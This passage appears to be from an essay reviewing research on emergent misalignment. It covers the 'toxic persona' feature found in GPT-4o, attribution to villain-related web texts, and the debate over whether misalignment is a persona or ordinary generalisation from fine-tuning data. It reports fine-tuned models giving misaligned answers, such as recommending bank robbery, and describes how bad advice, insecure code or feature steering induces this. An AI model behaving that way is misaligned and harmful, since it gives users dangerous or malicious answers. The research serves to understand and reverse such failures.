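To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

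Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Bad car advice is more likely to come from a villain than from a helpful assistant, so training on it strengthens the villain character. That would also affect the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks, because the villain has opinions about those too. The change is easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent.

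Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the texts that activated them most. Many of these texts were about villains, domination and abuse. Training the models on such documents, however, made them incoherent more often than malicious. Questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents were much more effective at causing misalignment, with up to 10.8 per cent of the trained models' answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may tie an existing persona to the role of assistant instead of teaching the model a new one. If so, the examples would be selecting a concept the model already has.

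This evidence is less independent than it seems. An autoencoder trained before the bad fine-tuning can only describe the change using features the model already had. As Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, their method shows which of those features grow or shrink, but would not reveal a new one. Steering shows that the existing features are enough to produce the misbehaviour, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also added something else.

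### The case against a general evil persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas makes emergent misalignment sound more mysterious than it is. They see it as ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves badly on prompts that resemble the ones it was trained on. To test this, they collected 822 real user prompts that could be answered in an evil way. Using the model as it was before the bad fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's hidden state was from the average for the training prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were.

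The nearer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that nearer prompts always got more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out a lot of variation, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In three of the four training sets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be evil. But the pattern also held for the insecure code, where the nearer prompts were not more open-ended.

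Li and colleagues also found that the format of the examples mattered. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Both changes reduced misalignment, by 52.5 per cent on average. The format should have mattered less if the model was learning only that its character is malicious.

The paper also gives evidence that different bad training sets do not all push a model in the same direction. No single direction accounts for misalignment in general, though several kinds of bad advice may share one. In the model Olmo, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers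 from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

Finally, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil. How evil the answers were then had no consistent relation to distance from the training examples. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples therefore seems to have a different effect from telling it to be evil.

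The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues found ten influential features, and different training sets activated different mixtures of them, with insecure code producing the most unusual mixture. A model could have several villainous characters to draw on and be more likely to play one when a question resembles those in its fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues' explanation also depends on what the model had before fine-tuning, because they measure resemblance by the original model's hidden states. Pretraining therefore determined which questions count as close to bad medical advice. Goodman's puzzle about grue showed that examples alone cannot determine what counts as similar, and the hidden states let researchers measure part of what does.

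### Villains and wrongness

If fine-tuning on a few thousand pieces of bad car advice can lead a model to recommend bank robbery, the model must link the two. People would link them because both are bad things to tell someone. A natural conclusion is that the model has a concept of badness, or even of wrongness, and that fine-tuning has reversed how it responds to that concept.

Another result makes it less likely that the concept involved is wrongness. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work produced emergent misalignment by training models to express tastes that are unpopular but not wrong, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In one Qwen model, the direction this training produced had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction for bad medical advice. Some of the similarity is probably due to format, since both datasets consist of ordinary questions and answers. But it also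 fits Liga and colleagues' finding that taste and morality shared attention heads. The models may be moving away from whatever people approve of, in matters of taste as well as morality.

The toxic persona feature could also represent a kind of speaker. Villains in fiction sneer, boast and announce their plans, and a model could learn how they talk without representing what is wrong with what they do. To test this, researchers could check whether the feature is active for a courteous official who signs an order to deport a family he knows to be innocent, and inactive for a foul-mouthed thug who jumps into a river to save a child. If the feature tracked how the characters talk, it would be a proxy for wrongdoing, even if it strongly controlled the model's behaviour.

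Even a feature that passed this test would have an odd role in the model's behaviour, because the steering experiments show that it can cause wrongdoing, while internalists are looking for a state that gives the model some motivation to avoid wrongdoing. A person who sets out to do evil because it is evil surely has the concept of evil, since they use it to choose what to do. A model that gives bad answers out of a strengthened habit of sounding like a villain may not be choosing them because they are evil. It would help to ask such a model to pick the worse of two plans in a situation unlike any in fiction, and see whether it picks the one that is actually worse or the one a villain would be more likely to boast about.
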